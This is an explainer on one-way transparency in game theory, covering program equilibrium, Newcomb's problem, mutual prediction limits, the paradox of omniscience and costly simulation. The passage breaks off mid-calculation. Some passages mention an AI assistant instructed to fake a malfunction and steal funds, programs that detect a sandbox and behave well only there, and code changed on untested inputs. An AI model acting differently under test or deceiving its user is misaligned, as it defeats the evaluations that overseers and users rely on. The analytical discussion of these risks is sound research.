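# When one agent can read another: unequal transparency between stronger and weaker agents

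## What does it mean for one agent to read another?

One-way transparency means that one party can simulate, inspect or predict how another will decide, while the other cannot do the same in return. The subject belongs partly to game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and partly to decision theory, where philosophers have argued since 1969 about how a person should choose when a good predictor has already predicted the choice. Computer programs have made the subject a practical concern, because someone with a program's code can often learn what it will do by running it.

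Most haggling involves a little one-way transparency. Suppose a buyer will pay up to $9,000 for a used car that the dealer would sell for $7,000. If neither knows the other's limit, the price could settle anywhere in between. But if the dealer has overheard the buyer mention the $9,000 limit on the phone, the dealer can ask for $8,900 and wait. The buyer has little basis for a counteroffer without knowing the dealer's limit.

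*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example with a machine. Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest, and she is considering letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage it. If the assistant does its job, it earns $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. But Bobble may have instructed it to fake a malfunction and steal the whole $150,000, and Alice, expecting this, declines. Then Bobble gives her part of the assistant's source code. This lets her run the program in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and see what it does before she hands over any money.

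The dealer and Alice are readers because each can simulate, inspect or predict the other side's decision procedure. The car buyer and Bobble, which acts through its AI, are read parties. The dealer's knowledge costs the buyer most of the gains from the deal, whereas Alice's lets Bobble earn $25,000 that it could not have earned while she distrusted it.

### Access and capability

Access is what a party can see or run of the other's procedure, such as its source code, its past choices, or the weights of a neural network (the numbers set by training). Capability is how much reasoning or computation a party can apply to what it sees. The stronger party does not always have more of both. The dealer needed only good hearing, and the best player in the world has no edge at rock-paper-scissors against a child who chooses each move by rolling a hidden die.

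*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes access separately from how well anyone uses it. In its model, each player submits a program and has a "transparency map". The map takes the opponent's actual program and returns a belief, meaning a probability for each program the opponent might have submitted. Under full transparency, the map puts all the probability on the true program. A constant map returns the same belief whatever program the opponent submits, and so reveals nothing. Much real-life access lies in between. A company may let outsiders query its model without showing them the weights, or one agent may know only that another comes from the same model family. Because each player has a separate map, one player's can be full while the other's is constant, which is the extreme case of one-way transparency.

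*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well models of differing capability read the same code. The experiment gave a dozen language models the complete Python code of 239 strategies for a repeated game of cooperation and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. Without a prompt to reason step by step, Mistral Small answered correctly 40.2 percent of the time, which is worse than a coin toss, and o4-mini, a model trained to reason before it answers, scored 87.6 percent. Asking Mistral Small to write out its reasoning raised its score to 79.7 percent. Both models are now old, so their scores matter less than the size of the gap between models with identical access.

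### Running, proving and predicting

The most direct way to read a program is to run a copy of it. Simulation shows the reader which action the program takes, without requiring the reader to understand how the program chose it. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that this is a large advantage when the program is a neural network with billions of weights.

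A single run covers only one situation, though, and is only as reliable as the copy. Kovařík and colleagues list several ways it can mislead. The other party might hand over fake code, or change the code after sharing it. The program might also detect that it is in a sandbox and behave well there, a greater concern as AI agents grow more capable. If the program makes random choices, the copy's choices may differ from the original's. The mathematical results of Kovařík and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the reader can foresee those choices too.

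A reader with the code can also try to prove what the program will do. In the model of Duclaux and colleagues, a program can search for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will take a given action. Their proof system is sound, meaning it proves only true statements, so a successful search gives certainty. One program they study, DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, so no opponent can take advantage of it as long as it has that opponent's true code.

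The weakness of relying on proof is that the search can fail. Failing to find a short proof of cooperation does not prove defection, yet DupocBot will defect against a perfectly cooperative opponent whose cooperation takes too long to prove. For a large neural network, the search may be hopeless from the start; Cooper and colleagues say it may be "difficult or impossible" to prove anything about the output. The proof must also be about the actual opponent. When Duclaux and colleagues give a version of DupocBot only a belief about its opponent, it loses its protection because the real opponent may not be among the programs it has examined.

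One agent can predict another statistically from its past behaviour, without seeing its code. People usually read one another this way. Nobody is fully transparent, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* observes that people predict each other often enough to count as at least "translucent". The reader gets only a probability, which holds only as long as the new situation resembles the old ones. A party that knows which of its choices others can observe may behave differently when unobserved. Duclaux and colleagues point out that if the reader has seen a program only on a set of test inputs, its owner can alter what it does on every other input without detection. Tests therefore restrain a program only if it cannot distinguish them from real use.

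### Best response, equilibrium and moving first

The small game in the table below, from Kovařík and colleagues, helps show what reading changes. One player picks a row and the other picks a column. Each cell gives the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given the other player's action. If the column player picks Left, the row player's best response is Down, which gives 2 instead of 0. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's choice is a best response to the other's, so neither gains by changing alone. This game has only one Nash equilibrium when the players choose without seeing each other's choice. Left gives the column player more than Right in both rows (3 against 2, and 1 against 0), so the column player picks Left and the row player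 picks Down. The row player gets 2 and the column player gets 1.

Now suppose the row player can read the column player, and the column player knows it. If the column player chooses Left, the row player will answer Down, and the column player will get 1. If the column player chooses Right, the row player will answer Up, and the column player will get 2. So the column player fixes on Right, an action that never made sense in the original game, and gets 2 while the row player gets 1. Economists would call the column player a Stackelberg leader, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, because it fixes its choice first, knowing that the other player will see it and respond. Being able to read the column player has halved the row player's payoff.

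That result assumes that the row player always looks (the result is different in games where the row player must give up some payoff to look). It also assumes that the column player knows about the reading. A column player who didn't know would still pick Left, and the row player would still get 2.

### Games between programs

If both agents can read each other, much more becomes possible. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, imagine two charitable funds, each with $10,000 to give away. Both value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units, whichever fund spends it. Each values a dollar it spends on cleaning its own town's streets at 3 units, and cares nothing for the other town's streets. If both give to the climate, each gets 40,000 units. If both clean streets, each gets 30,000. If one cleans streets while the other gives to the climate, the first gets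 50,000 and the second gets 20,000. Each fund does better by cleaning streets whatever the other does, but both would prefer that both gave to the climate. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example of a game in which individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off. Here, cooperating means giving to the climate and defecting means cleaning streets.

Suppose each fund hands its decision to a program, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) set out the theory of such program games. It starts from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. If both funds submit the program "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect", the programs match and both cooperate. If one fund submits anything else, the other's program defects,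 and the fund that switched gets at most 30,000 units instead of 40,000, so neither fund gains by switching. Tennenholtz calls such a set of programs a program equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium in the game of choosing programs.

More generally, Tennenholtz proved that in any game, a program equilibrium can produce any outcome that the players can reach through their own strategies and that gives each player at least their threat point. A player's threat point is the most that player can get when all the others try to minimize that player's payoff. The programs play their agreed parts as long as all their texts match, and punish any player whose text differs. The result requires every program to eventually stop and choose an action, which Tennenholtz ensured by allowing only programs without loops.

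The test for identical text is fragile, because adding one harmless line to either program makes both funds defect. Later programs look at behaviour instead. DupocBot does this by proof. Another program, described by Conitzer and Oesterheld, cooperates outright 1 percent of the time and otherwise runs its opponent and copies what the opponent does. Without the 1 percent, two such programs would keep running each other and never finish. Some real programs can examine one another. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) gives the example of smart contracts, which are programs on the Ethereum blockchain that carry out agreements.

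If one fund loses its access to the other, the two funds stop cooperating. The fund being read can then choose only an action, while the fund reading it can choose a rule: always cooperate, always defect, imitate the other fund, or do the opposite. The table gives payoffs in thousands of units, with those of the fund being read first.

| Read fund | Always cooperate | Always defect | Imitate | Do the opposite |
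|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 40, 40 | 20, 50 | 40, 40 | 20, 50 |
| Defects | 50, 20 | 30, 30 | 30, 30 | 50, 20 |

If the read fund expected the reader to imitate it, it would cooperate and get 40 instead of 30. But once the read fund cooperates, the reader gets 50 by defecting and only 40 by imitating. The read fund can foresee this, so the only equilibrium is for both to clean their streets, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows for the Prisoner's Dilemma in general. The read fund cannot reward imitation because it cannot see which rule the reader has adopted. If it could respond to the rule itself, cooperating with an imitator and defecting against the rest, mutual cooperation would be an equilibrium again.

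Alice and Bobble do better with one-way reading because Alice's best response to seeing that the assistant is honest is to trust it. The reading fund, by contrast, does best to defect when it sees that the other will cooperate.

Access must also reveal something about behaviour to matter. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player could always replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent, the equilibria in which no player randomises lead to exactly the outcomes of the ordinary game, where no player reads another.

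### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers came to one-way transparency through a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the usual version, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a person faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. The person may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already guessed the choice. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the person to take only that box, and is empty if it expected the person to take both. The person knows all this.

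One standard answer is to take both boxes, because the contents can no longer change and taking both yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds. The other is to take only the opaque box, because people who do so almost always leave with $1,000,000, while people who take both almost always leave with $1,000.

The predictor is a reader, and the person choosing is the read party. As Kovařík and colleagues note, this literature usually treats the predictor as filling the box by a fixed, known rule, with no interests of its own. The puzzle is therefore only about the read party's choice, even in a later variant where the person can simulate the predictor.

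How a case of one-way transparency turns out depends partly on whether the agent being read chose its procedure knowing that someone would read it. The car buyer did not, and pays more as a result. A buyer who had expected the dealer to learn the limit could have arranged beforehand to be unable to spend more than $7,500. Even some defenders of taking both boxes accept that a person who expects to meet Newcomb's predictor should first cultivate a disposition to take only one.

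It also matters whether the two sides' interests conflict completely or only in part. If one player wins a dollar by guessing the number the other has picked, and loses a dollar by missing, their interests conflict completely, and the picker can only be harmed by being read. The other examples involve partial conflict. The car buyer and the dealer want different prices, but both would rather have a sale than none, and Alice and Bobble each stand to gain $25,000 if she can find a reason to trust Bobble's AI.

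## Can two agents each predict the other?

Two agents can rarely predict each other completely at the same time, even when either could predict the other alone. Philosophers encountered this limit in the 1960s while arguing about determinism and free will, and programmers encounter it when two programs try to simulate each other. It is a large part of why full transparency is so often one-sided.

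### Scriven's avoider

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that some choices cannot be predicted however much the predictor knows. He imagined an avoider, someone who cares more about surprising the predictor than about which option she gets. Suppose she values option A at 10, option B at 7 and a surprise at 5. If she thinks the predictor expects A, she takes B, because 7 plus 5 is more than 10. If she thinks the predictor expects B, she takes A and gets 15.

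In Scriven's set-up, the agent being predicted can work out the prediction herself, because she knows what information the predictor has and has time to derive everything that follows from it before she must choose. If the information implied that she would take A, she would find this out and take B. So the information implies either a false prediction or none at all. Pollsters can stop a forecast from changing an election by not publishing it, but withholding a prediction doesn't work against someone who can redo the calculation.

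Reversing its forecast does not help the predictor, because the avoider copies the whole calculation, including any reversals, and acts against the final forecast.

The avoider could also choose at random. The predictor would then have a one-in-two chance of guessing right between two options, and one in a hundred among a hundred. Copying the predictor's calculation, when it works, removes even that chance. Scriven noted that it would be simple to program a computer to behave like the avoider.

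### Who has time to finish?

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson replied that Scriven had tacitly assumed that the predictor and the avoider can both have enough time to finish their calculations. The predictor needs enough time to finish predicting the avoider, since failing for lack of time shows very little. The avoider needs enough time to finish copying the predictor. But the time each needs depends on how much calculating the other does, and Scriven gave no reason to think that both can have enough at once.

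Suppose the predictor follows the avoider's reasoning one step at a time, then needs 10 more steps to record a forecast. The avoider likewise follows the predictor's reasoning step by step, then needs 10 more steps to do the opposite of the forecast. Each would have to take 10 more steps than the other, so they cannot both finish. An agent that runs out of steps has to guess or fall back on habit.

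| Predictor has | Avoider has | Predictor would need | Avoider would need | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 510 | 520 | The predictor finishes and is right |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,010 | 1,010 | Neither finishes, and both guess |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,020 | 1,010 | The predictor guesses, and the avoider copies the guess and does the opposite |

The predictor and the avoider can both finish only if each takes at least 10 more steps than the other, which is impossible.

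Allowing shortcuts doesn't make Scriven's argument work. Suppose each agent could work out the other's result in half the steps the other takes, plus the same 10. Both could then finish in 20 steps. The prediction would have to be right, because the predictor calculated it without error, but also wrong, because the avoider knew it and did the opposite. This is a contradiction, so two agents cannot both have such a shortcut against each other. Lewis and Richardson therefore concluded that Scriven's argument disproves its own hidden premise.

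They thought that ordinary language made the premise easy to miss. For any avoider there could be a predictor with enough time, and vice versa. But it doesn't follow that both could have enough time against each other, just as two countries can't each have the larger army.

Scriven might have said instead that the avoider has no limit and puts off choosing until she has finished. Lewis and Richardson answered that the predictor could then be unlimited too. If either finished, the other could eventually finish as well, which would bring back the contradiction, so both would have to go on calculating forever. Scriven had wanted an avoider who escapes every predictor, but Lewis and Richardson accepted only the weaker conclusion that for every predictor there could be some avoider who escapes it.

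### When the avoider sees the forecast

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, objected that speed does not matter. In their version, the predictor must write 0 or 1 on a slip of paper at a set time before a voter chooses between 0 and 1. The voter sees the slip and votes the other way, so no amount of computing power can make the written forecast correct. The predictor may even know how the voter will vote. If it always writes 0 when it cannot find a correct answer, it knows that the vote will be 1, but writing 1 would make the vote 0.

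This is a good objection to treating the problem as only a race, but it depends on the voter seeing the slip in time. The avoider in the table had to reconstruct the forecast, which took more steps the longer the predictor worked, whereas the voter only has to read it. Extra computing power can therefore protect a forecast only while it stays secret.

Rummens and Cuypers grant that a much faster predictor could succeed by waiting until the voter has no time left to react, but they think a forecast made that late hardly counts as a prediction. That seems fair in a debate about determinism, but a card player who learns an opponent's move a second early can still benefit from it.

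The problem also disappears if the voter goes along with forecasts, since whatever the predictor writes will come true. An observer outside the universe could also predict the voter without difficulty, because nothing inside could react to its forecasts. Rummens and Cuypers point out that ordinary science gets close enough to this position. Astronomers can forecast where Jupiter will be because their calculations have practically no effect on its orbit.

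Philosophers still disagree about why a perfect predictor cannot coexist with a device that always does something other than what it is told it will do. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, considers a device that turns on a green light when given the forecast "red", and a red light when given "green". Dorst explains the conflict by treating laws of nature as summaries of everything that ever happens, including the device's future behaviour. On this view, a predictor with such a device in its future cannot yet know the laws. Measurement error cannot be the whole explanation, because an engineer could build the device so that small errors didn't affect the light. The limit on prediction holds whether or not Dorst is right about its cause.

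### Programs that simulate each other

Mutual prediction can fail even if neither agent tries to avoid being predicted. Suppose two programs each have the instruction "run the other program against me, then copy what it does". The first starts by running the second, which starts by running the first, and so on without end, so neither ever chooses an action. As before, each program would have to take more steps than the other, which is impossible.

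One such program causes no trouble by itself. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld explains that a player could submit the copying program first and let the other player respond. If the second player submits a program that simply cooperates or simply defects, the copying program runs it once and does the same. The second player therefore does best to cooperate.

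A program can also defeat a forecaster deliberately. Imagine a forecaster F that takes any program's code and is supposed to report, correctly and in finite time, whether that program will cooperate. Someone who has F's code can write a program D as follows:

1. Run F on D's own code.
2. If F forecasts cooperation, defect.
3. If F forecasts defection, cooperate.

Whatever F reports about D is false, so F either makes a mistake or never finishes. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. In a table with a row for every program and a column for every program's code, D would reverse the entry on the diagonal, where a program is paired with its own code. Dorst notes that Alan Turing's proof about the halting problem has the same structure. Turing showed that no program can correctly tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

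D is hard to predict only for F, though. If F takes 1,000 steps to examine D, D takes a little longer than that to act. Another forecaster with 2,000 steps can run D and report what it does, as long as D contains no copy of that forecaster. The diagonal argument rules out a forecaster that works on every program, but not one that works on a particular, smaller program.

### Stopping at random

The best-known way to let two programs simulate each other is to give each a small chance of acting without simulating the other. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed such a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without running its opponent. Otherwise, it runs its opponent and copies the resulting action. Conitzer and Oesterheld's example of the two charitable funds uses this program with ε set to 1 percent.

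When two copies meet, each will probably simulate its opponent, the simulated opponent will probably simulate the first program, and the chain continues until some program in it happens to cooperate without running a simulation. The program one level up cooperates in response, and so does each program above it, up to the real one. Both programs therefore always cooperate, even though each occasionally skips the simulation.

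The chance of exactly k nested calls is (1 − ε)^k × ε, and the average number is (1 − ε)/ε. That is 9 calls if ε is 10 percent and 99 if it is 1 percent. With ε at 1 percent, about 0.7 percent of runs go at least 500 calls deep. Filan calls this back-and-forth a little wasteful. Oesterheld agrees and suggests that a clever compiler could detect that the calls only pass "cooperate" along, and skip them.

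A smaller ε requires more computation but leaves less to exploit. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. A program that always defects gets 4 when the copying program cooperates unconditionally, which happens with probability ε, and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 3ε. When ε is 1 percent, that average is 1.03, compared with the 3 it could have had by cooperating. Defecting beats cooperating only when ε is above two-thirds. The copying program also cooperates with programs that search for proofs of cooperation instead of running their opponents.

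The method assumes that each side has the other's true code and time for a long chain of calls, and that programs act in simulation as they do in reality. It also works poorly with more than two players. Cooper and colleagues note that in a three-player game each program must simulate two others, so each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. If ε is 1 percent, that average is 1.98, and the tenth level would have more than 900 simulations.

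One solution gives all the programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below a small threshold ε. If the list begins 0.42, 0.87, 0.31, 0.004, and only the last of these is below ε, the count is three. The program then simulates all the players, but removes at least one number from the front of the list before passing it on, so every simulated program has a count of two or less. A program with a count of zero acts immediately, so the simulations in this example go at most three deep, however many players there are. Without a shared list, a version of the method still works, but it can sustain fewer outcomes.

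Random stopping ends the loop, but it doesn't give both agents a useful forecast when one is trying not to match the other. Suppose one program wins by matching its opponent's choice of heads or tails, and the other wins by not matching. Each picks heads 1 percent of the time without simulating the other. Otherwise, the first simulates the second and copies its choice, while the second simulates the first and does the opposite. Both programs finish, but the first matches the second only half the time, no better than chance.

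### Simulating both agents together

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies a device that simulates both agents at once and shows them the result before they act. A single simulation is not enough to make them cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. After watching it, they know that they are in the real world and that nobody will react to what they do next, so they defect.

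The researchers therefore gave the simulated agents a device of their own, which simulates another pair, and so on. Each device has a small chance, say 1 percent, of failing to run, which keeps the chain finite. When a device fails, the pair using it acts immediately. The pair one level up sees those actions and then acts. Each later pair sees all the earlier actions before acting, up to the real agents. Only the real agents' actions affect the payoffs.

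An agent in this position cannot tell whether it is real or simulated. Suppose both agents follow the rule "cooperate unless any earlier simulation shows a defection". With the payoffs above, an agent that cooperates gets 3. An agent that defects has a 1 percent chance of being real, in which case it gets 4. Otherwise it is in a simulation. The real agents will then see the defection and defect too, so the payoff is 1. Defecting yields 1.03 on average, so both agents cooperate.

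Kovarik and colleagues prove that this game is strategically equivalent to playing the original game repeatedly, with each round counting 99 percent as much as the one before. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round. The game therefore has the bad outcomes of repeated games as well as the good ones. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and one agent could insist on an unfair arrangement in which the other must accept being exploited whenever the number of simulations is divisible by 10.

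The device needs both agents' code, so both have to agree to take part. They must also care only about what happens in the real world. The most doubtful assumption is that they cannot tell a simulation from reality. Kovarik and colleagues acknowledge that a capable enough agent might always find some experiment that reveals the difference. An agent that knew it was in a simulation would have no reason to act as it would outside.

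### What makes one-way prediction possible

A reader can simulate another agent if it has more steps available than that agent uses to make its decision, even if the reader is less capable overall. A laptop can easily simulate a supercomputer that sets its price by a 500-step rule, provided the laptop has the rule. If the supercomputer uses a trillion steps to set the price, the laptop will need a shortcut or a statistical guess.

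Memory imposes a similar limit. Two programs can store each other's code, but they can't both keep a complete, uncompressed copy of everything the other has in memory while it decides, because each memory would have to be larger than the other.

If only one of two agents can read the other's procedure, it may be able to predict the other even when both have the same speed and size. The other agent cannot simulate the reader, so the reader can finish its simulation without having to simulate itself in turn. The reader must also keep its prediction from the other agent until that agent has committed to a choice. The other agent can still make its choice unpredictable by choosing at random, if the reader cannot predict its source of randomness.

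Scriven observed that if a predictor acts on what it knows, for example in a limited war, the other side may notice and either work out what the predictor knows or start choosing at random. He advised a predictor with secret information about an opponent to save it until using it would bring a very large gain.

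## Why can the better predictor end up with less?

A predictor that never makes a mistake can still end up with less than the person it predicts when that person knows about the predictor's ability and chooses with it in mind.

### The number game

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) present a game that Vladimir Slepnev described in 2011. A human and an AI each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars it wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The AI can simulate the human completely. The human doesn't quite know how the AI works, but she has heard that it is a very powerful predictor.

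She expects the AI to foresee her number and write whatever pays it most, so she writes 9. The AI foresees this and writes 1, because anything higher would leave it with nothing.

| Human writes | AI's best reply | Human gets | AI gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | $3 | $7 |
| 5 | 5 | $5 | $5 |
| 9 | 1 | $9 | $1 |
| 10 | Any number | $10 if the AI writes 0, otherwise nothing | Nothing |

She writes 9 instead of 10 because a 10 would leave the AI with nothing no matter what it wrote, so it would have no reason to write the 0 she needs.

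Two people who couldn't predict each other might well both write 5. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that more predictive power can harm an agent, and say that the human seems almost to have an "epistemic high ground". She cannot simulate the AI, but she knows how it will reply to each number she might write, which is all she needs to know.

Once she has settled on a number, predicting it can only help the AI. If she were going to write 9 in any case, an AI that couldn't predict her might write 5 and get nothing, so prediction would earn it a dollar. Being able to predict her costs the AI money only because she would not have dared to write 9 against an opponent that couldn't.

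### Chicken with a driver who sees ahead

The political scientist Steven Brams, in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* (1983), found the same problem in Chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and each must swerve or go straight. Stanford University's *Chicken* gives each driver's usual order of preference: going straight while the other swerves, both swerving, swerving alone, and crashing. The table ranks these outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the foreseeing driver's rank first.

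| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeing driver swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Foreseeing driver goes straight | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Suppose one driver can foresee what a second driver will do, and the second driver knows this. If the second driver swerves, the first will go straight, and the second gets 2. If the second driver goes straight, the first will swerve to avoid a crash, and the second gets 4. So the second driver goes straight, and the first has to give way despite having perfect foresight. Brams called this the paradox of omniscience.

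In both games, the player being read is in effect a Stackelberg leader, even if both players act at the same moment. Brams (1982) observes in *Belief in God* that giving one player foresight amounts to making the other move first, because either way the player with foresight knows the other's choice before choosing.

### How many games have this problem?

Chicken is one of 78 distinct games in which two players have two options each and rank the four possible outcomes without ties. Brams found that six of these games, including Chicken, are vulnerable to the paradox. In these six, a player known to have foresight misses its best outcome while the other player gets its own, and neither has a dominant strategy (an option that is best whatever the other player does) that would have produced this result anyway.

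All six games have two Nash equilibria, one best for each player. When one player has foresight, they reach the equilibrium that is best for the other. In three of the games the player with foresight still gets its second-best outcome, while in Chicken it gets its second-worst. In the remaining two, how much it loses depends on which player has the foresight.

In Brams's six games, the better predictor does worse than its opponent. It is less clear that the better predictor does worse than it would have without foresight. Two drivers without foresight might both swerve, but they might also crash, or either might win.

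He also found two games in which the foreseeing player gets its second-worst outcome and the other player gets its second-best, although another outcome would be better for both. The table shows a game of this kind, with the foreseeing player's rank first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 3, 4 | 2, 3 |
| Down | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In this game the harm is definite. As in the earlier game with these labels, the column player picks Left if the row player cannot foresee its choice, and Right if the row player can. Switching to Right gives the column player 3 instead of 2, while the reader falls from 4 to 2. Both would prefer Up and Left, but they cannot reach it because a reader who foresees Left does better by playing Down.

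### When prediction stops hurting the predictor

If the human in the number game has never heard of the AI's ability to predict her, she may well write 5, and the AI will get $5. If she is cautious and writes 3, it will get $7. The ability doesn't reduce the AI's winnings as long as she doesn't know about it. But if she writes 9 because of a false rumour that the AI can predict her, and the AI writes 5, they both get nothing.

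Her plan can work even if the predictor is imperfect. Suppose the AI foresees her number with probability p and otherwise writes 5. Writing 9 then earns her 9p dollars on average, while writing 5 earns her $5 for certain. She should write 9 if p is above 5/9, or about 56 percent.

Chicken can require much greater accuracy, because a crash may be far worse than a lost bet. Suppose winning is worth 3 to the other driver, swerving alone is worth 1, and a crash is worth −1,000. If the foreseeing driver has a 1 percent chance of misreading the situation and going straight, the other driver's average payoff from going straight is about −7, so swerving would be better. Brams's rankings cannot show this because they give only the order of the outcomes, not how far apart they are.

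The human's plan also relies on the AI always choosing its best response. If she knew that the AI would write 5 no matter what it foresaw, she would write 5 too. But the AI would have to make her believe this. If she wrote 9 anyway, keeping to 5 would cost the AI a dollar. The result can also change if the AI can refuse to predict her choice and she can see that it has refused.

Foresight makes no difference to a reader that has a dominant strategy. A driver who would rather crash than swerve goes straight whatever the other driver does. Brams gives a theological example where God chooses whether to reveal himself and a person chooses whether to believe in him. God mainly wants the person to believe, and also prefers to stay hidden. The person mainly wants to be right, and also prefers to believe. Staying hidden is better for God whatever the person does, so the person doesn't believe. God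 gets his second-worst outcome and the person gets their second-best, even though God can foresee the person's choice.

If the person could foresee God's choice instead, and God knew it, both would do better. God would reveal himself, because he could count on the person to respond by believing. He would get his second-best outcome and the person would get their best. The agent being read again gains by moving first, but here its choice also helps the agent reading it.

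The party being read must also be able to stick to its choice. This is easy in Chicken, because once the foreseeing driver has swerved, the other driver has no reason not to go straight. It is harder in the game with Left and Right. Once the reader has chosen Up, the column player gets 4 from Left but only 3 from Right. If the column player can switch at the last moment, the reader will foresee the switch, choose Down, and get 4 after all. Even in the number game, if a human means to write 9 but is going to lose her nerve and write 5, the AI will predict the 5 and write 5 itself.

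Being read doesn't help a player if the two players' interests conflict completely. An AI that wanted only to minimise the human's winnings would answer her 9 with a 10, and she would get nothing. She can push the AI down to $1 only because it would rather have a dollar than ruin the deal. At the other extreme, if both players want the same outcome, foresight can only help them reach it. Prediction hurts the predictor when both players want to avoid the same bad result but disagree about which of the better results they want.

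### Can further moves repair the problem?

Brams thought a player with foresight could escape the paradox if the players could keep moving after their first choices. He later developed this idea into the theory of moves. Under the rules in the textbook chapter *Theory of Moves*, play starts in one of the four cells of the table. Either player may switch to its other option, then the other player may switch in reply, and so on until the player whose turn it is decides to stay. Play also ends if it returns to the starting cell. The players receive payoffs only from the final cell, and both look ahead before they move.

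Suppose the foreseeing driver in Chicken has swerved and the other driver is going straight, so that they stand to get 2 and 4. Under the new rules:

1. The foreseeing driver steers back onto a collision course.
2. The other driver can now either stay in the worst cell or swerve and get 2, and so swerves.
3. The foreseeing driver now has the best outcome, 4, and stays there.

The other driver therefore gets 2 instead of 4 by going straight against the foreseeing driver. If both drivers start by swerving, neither gains by switching, because the other would respond in the same way, so both keep swerving and get 3.

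Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, replies that the paradox has no resolution in normal games, where each player chooses once and a simple table describes the game. Jordan concludes that omniscience is an asset in some games and a liability in others, and that it is not the only divine property that can be a liability.

The payoffs in Chicken support Jordan's reply. Once the other driver is certain to go straight, the driver who foresees this can get only 2 by swerving or 1 by crashing, and further thought can't make 1 the better choice. Brams's repair gives the drivers extra moves, which turns Chicken into a different game. He acknowledges in the preface to the second edition of *Superior Beings* (2007) that the game theory he uses there is "nonstandard".

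But the paradox depends on more than omniscience. In Jordan's statement of it, the opponent has to know about the omniscience. The omniscient player must also be certain to choose its best response. An omniscient driver who had convinced everyone that he or she would never swerve would win at Chicken, even if each player had only one choice to make.

*Theory of Moves* defends its rules by arguing that most real conflicts begin with the players already in some situation, which each decides whether to change, rather than with two simultaneous choices. This is reasonable for two countries negotiating a treaty, which can withdraw an offer and make another before anything takes effect. It is less reasonable for the drivers, who can steer back onto a collision course only while there is enough road left. It doesn't apply to the number game, because each player writes one number and cannot change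 it.

Further moves don't fix the problem in every game. Brams found a second paradox of omniscience, which can arise in six games, and he warns in *Superior Beings* that further moves may not resolve it.

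## What does one-way access do to a game?

One-way access can help both players, help one and harm the other, or harm both, depending on the payoffs and on how much the reader must give up to look. In the number game and Chicken, the better predictor always looks. Kovařík and colleagues studied games in which the reader decides whether looking is worth that loss.

### Adding a "simulate" action

The model starts with an ordinary game in which two players choose at the same time, each from a limited list of actions. One player, the reader, has an extra action, "simulate", at a cost c. A reader who simulates learns exactly what the other player, the read party, will do and plays a best response to it. If the read party's action is b, the reader gets its highest possible payoff against b, minus c, and the read party gets whatever b earns against that best response. The read party knows how likely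 the reader is to simulate, but not whether it has done so.

Suppose Alice must pay a programmer $7,000 to run the code of Bobble's AI assistant in a sandbox. The table gives payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Walk out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Simulate | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

The bottom row follows from the other two. If the simulation shows that the AI will cooperate, Alice trusts it and gets 25 − 7 = 18. If it shows that the AI will steal her money, she walks out and loses only the fee.

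In the equilibrium where Alice uses simulation, both players randomise. If she simulated every time, Bobble, the AI, would always cooperate, and she could save the fee by trusting it without simulating. But if she always did that, Bobble would do better to steal.

Bobble is willing to randomise only if cooperating and defecting have the same expected payoff. Cooperating earns 25 whether or not Alice simulates. Defecting earns 150 if she trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates. If t is the probability that she trusts blindly, then 150t = 25, so t is 1/6 and Alice simulates with probability 5/6.

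Alice must also be indifferent between her two options. Let d be the probability that the AI defects:

- Trusting blindly gives her 25(1 − d) − 100d, which is 25 − 125d.
- Simulating gives her 25(1 − d) − 7, which is 18 − 25d.

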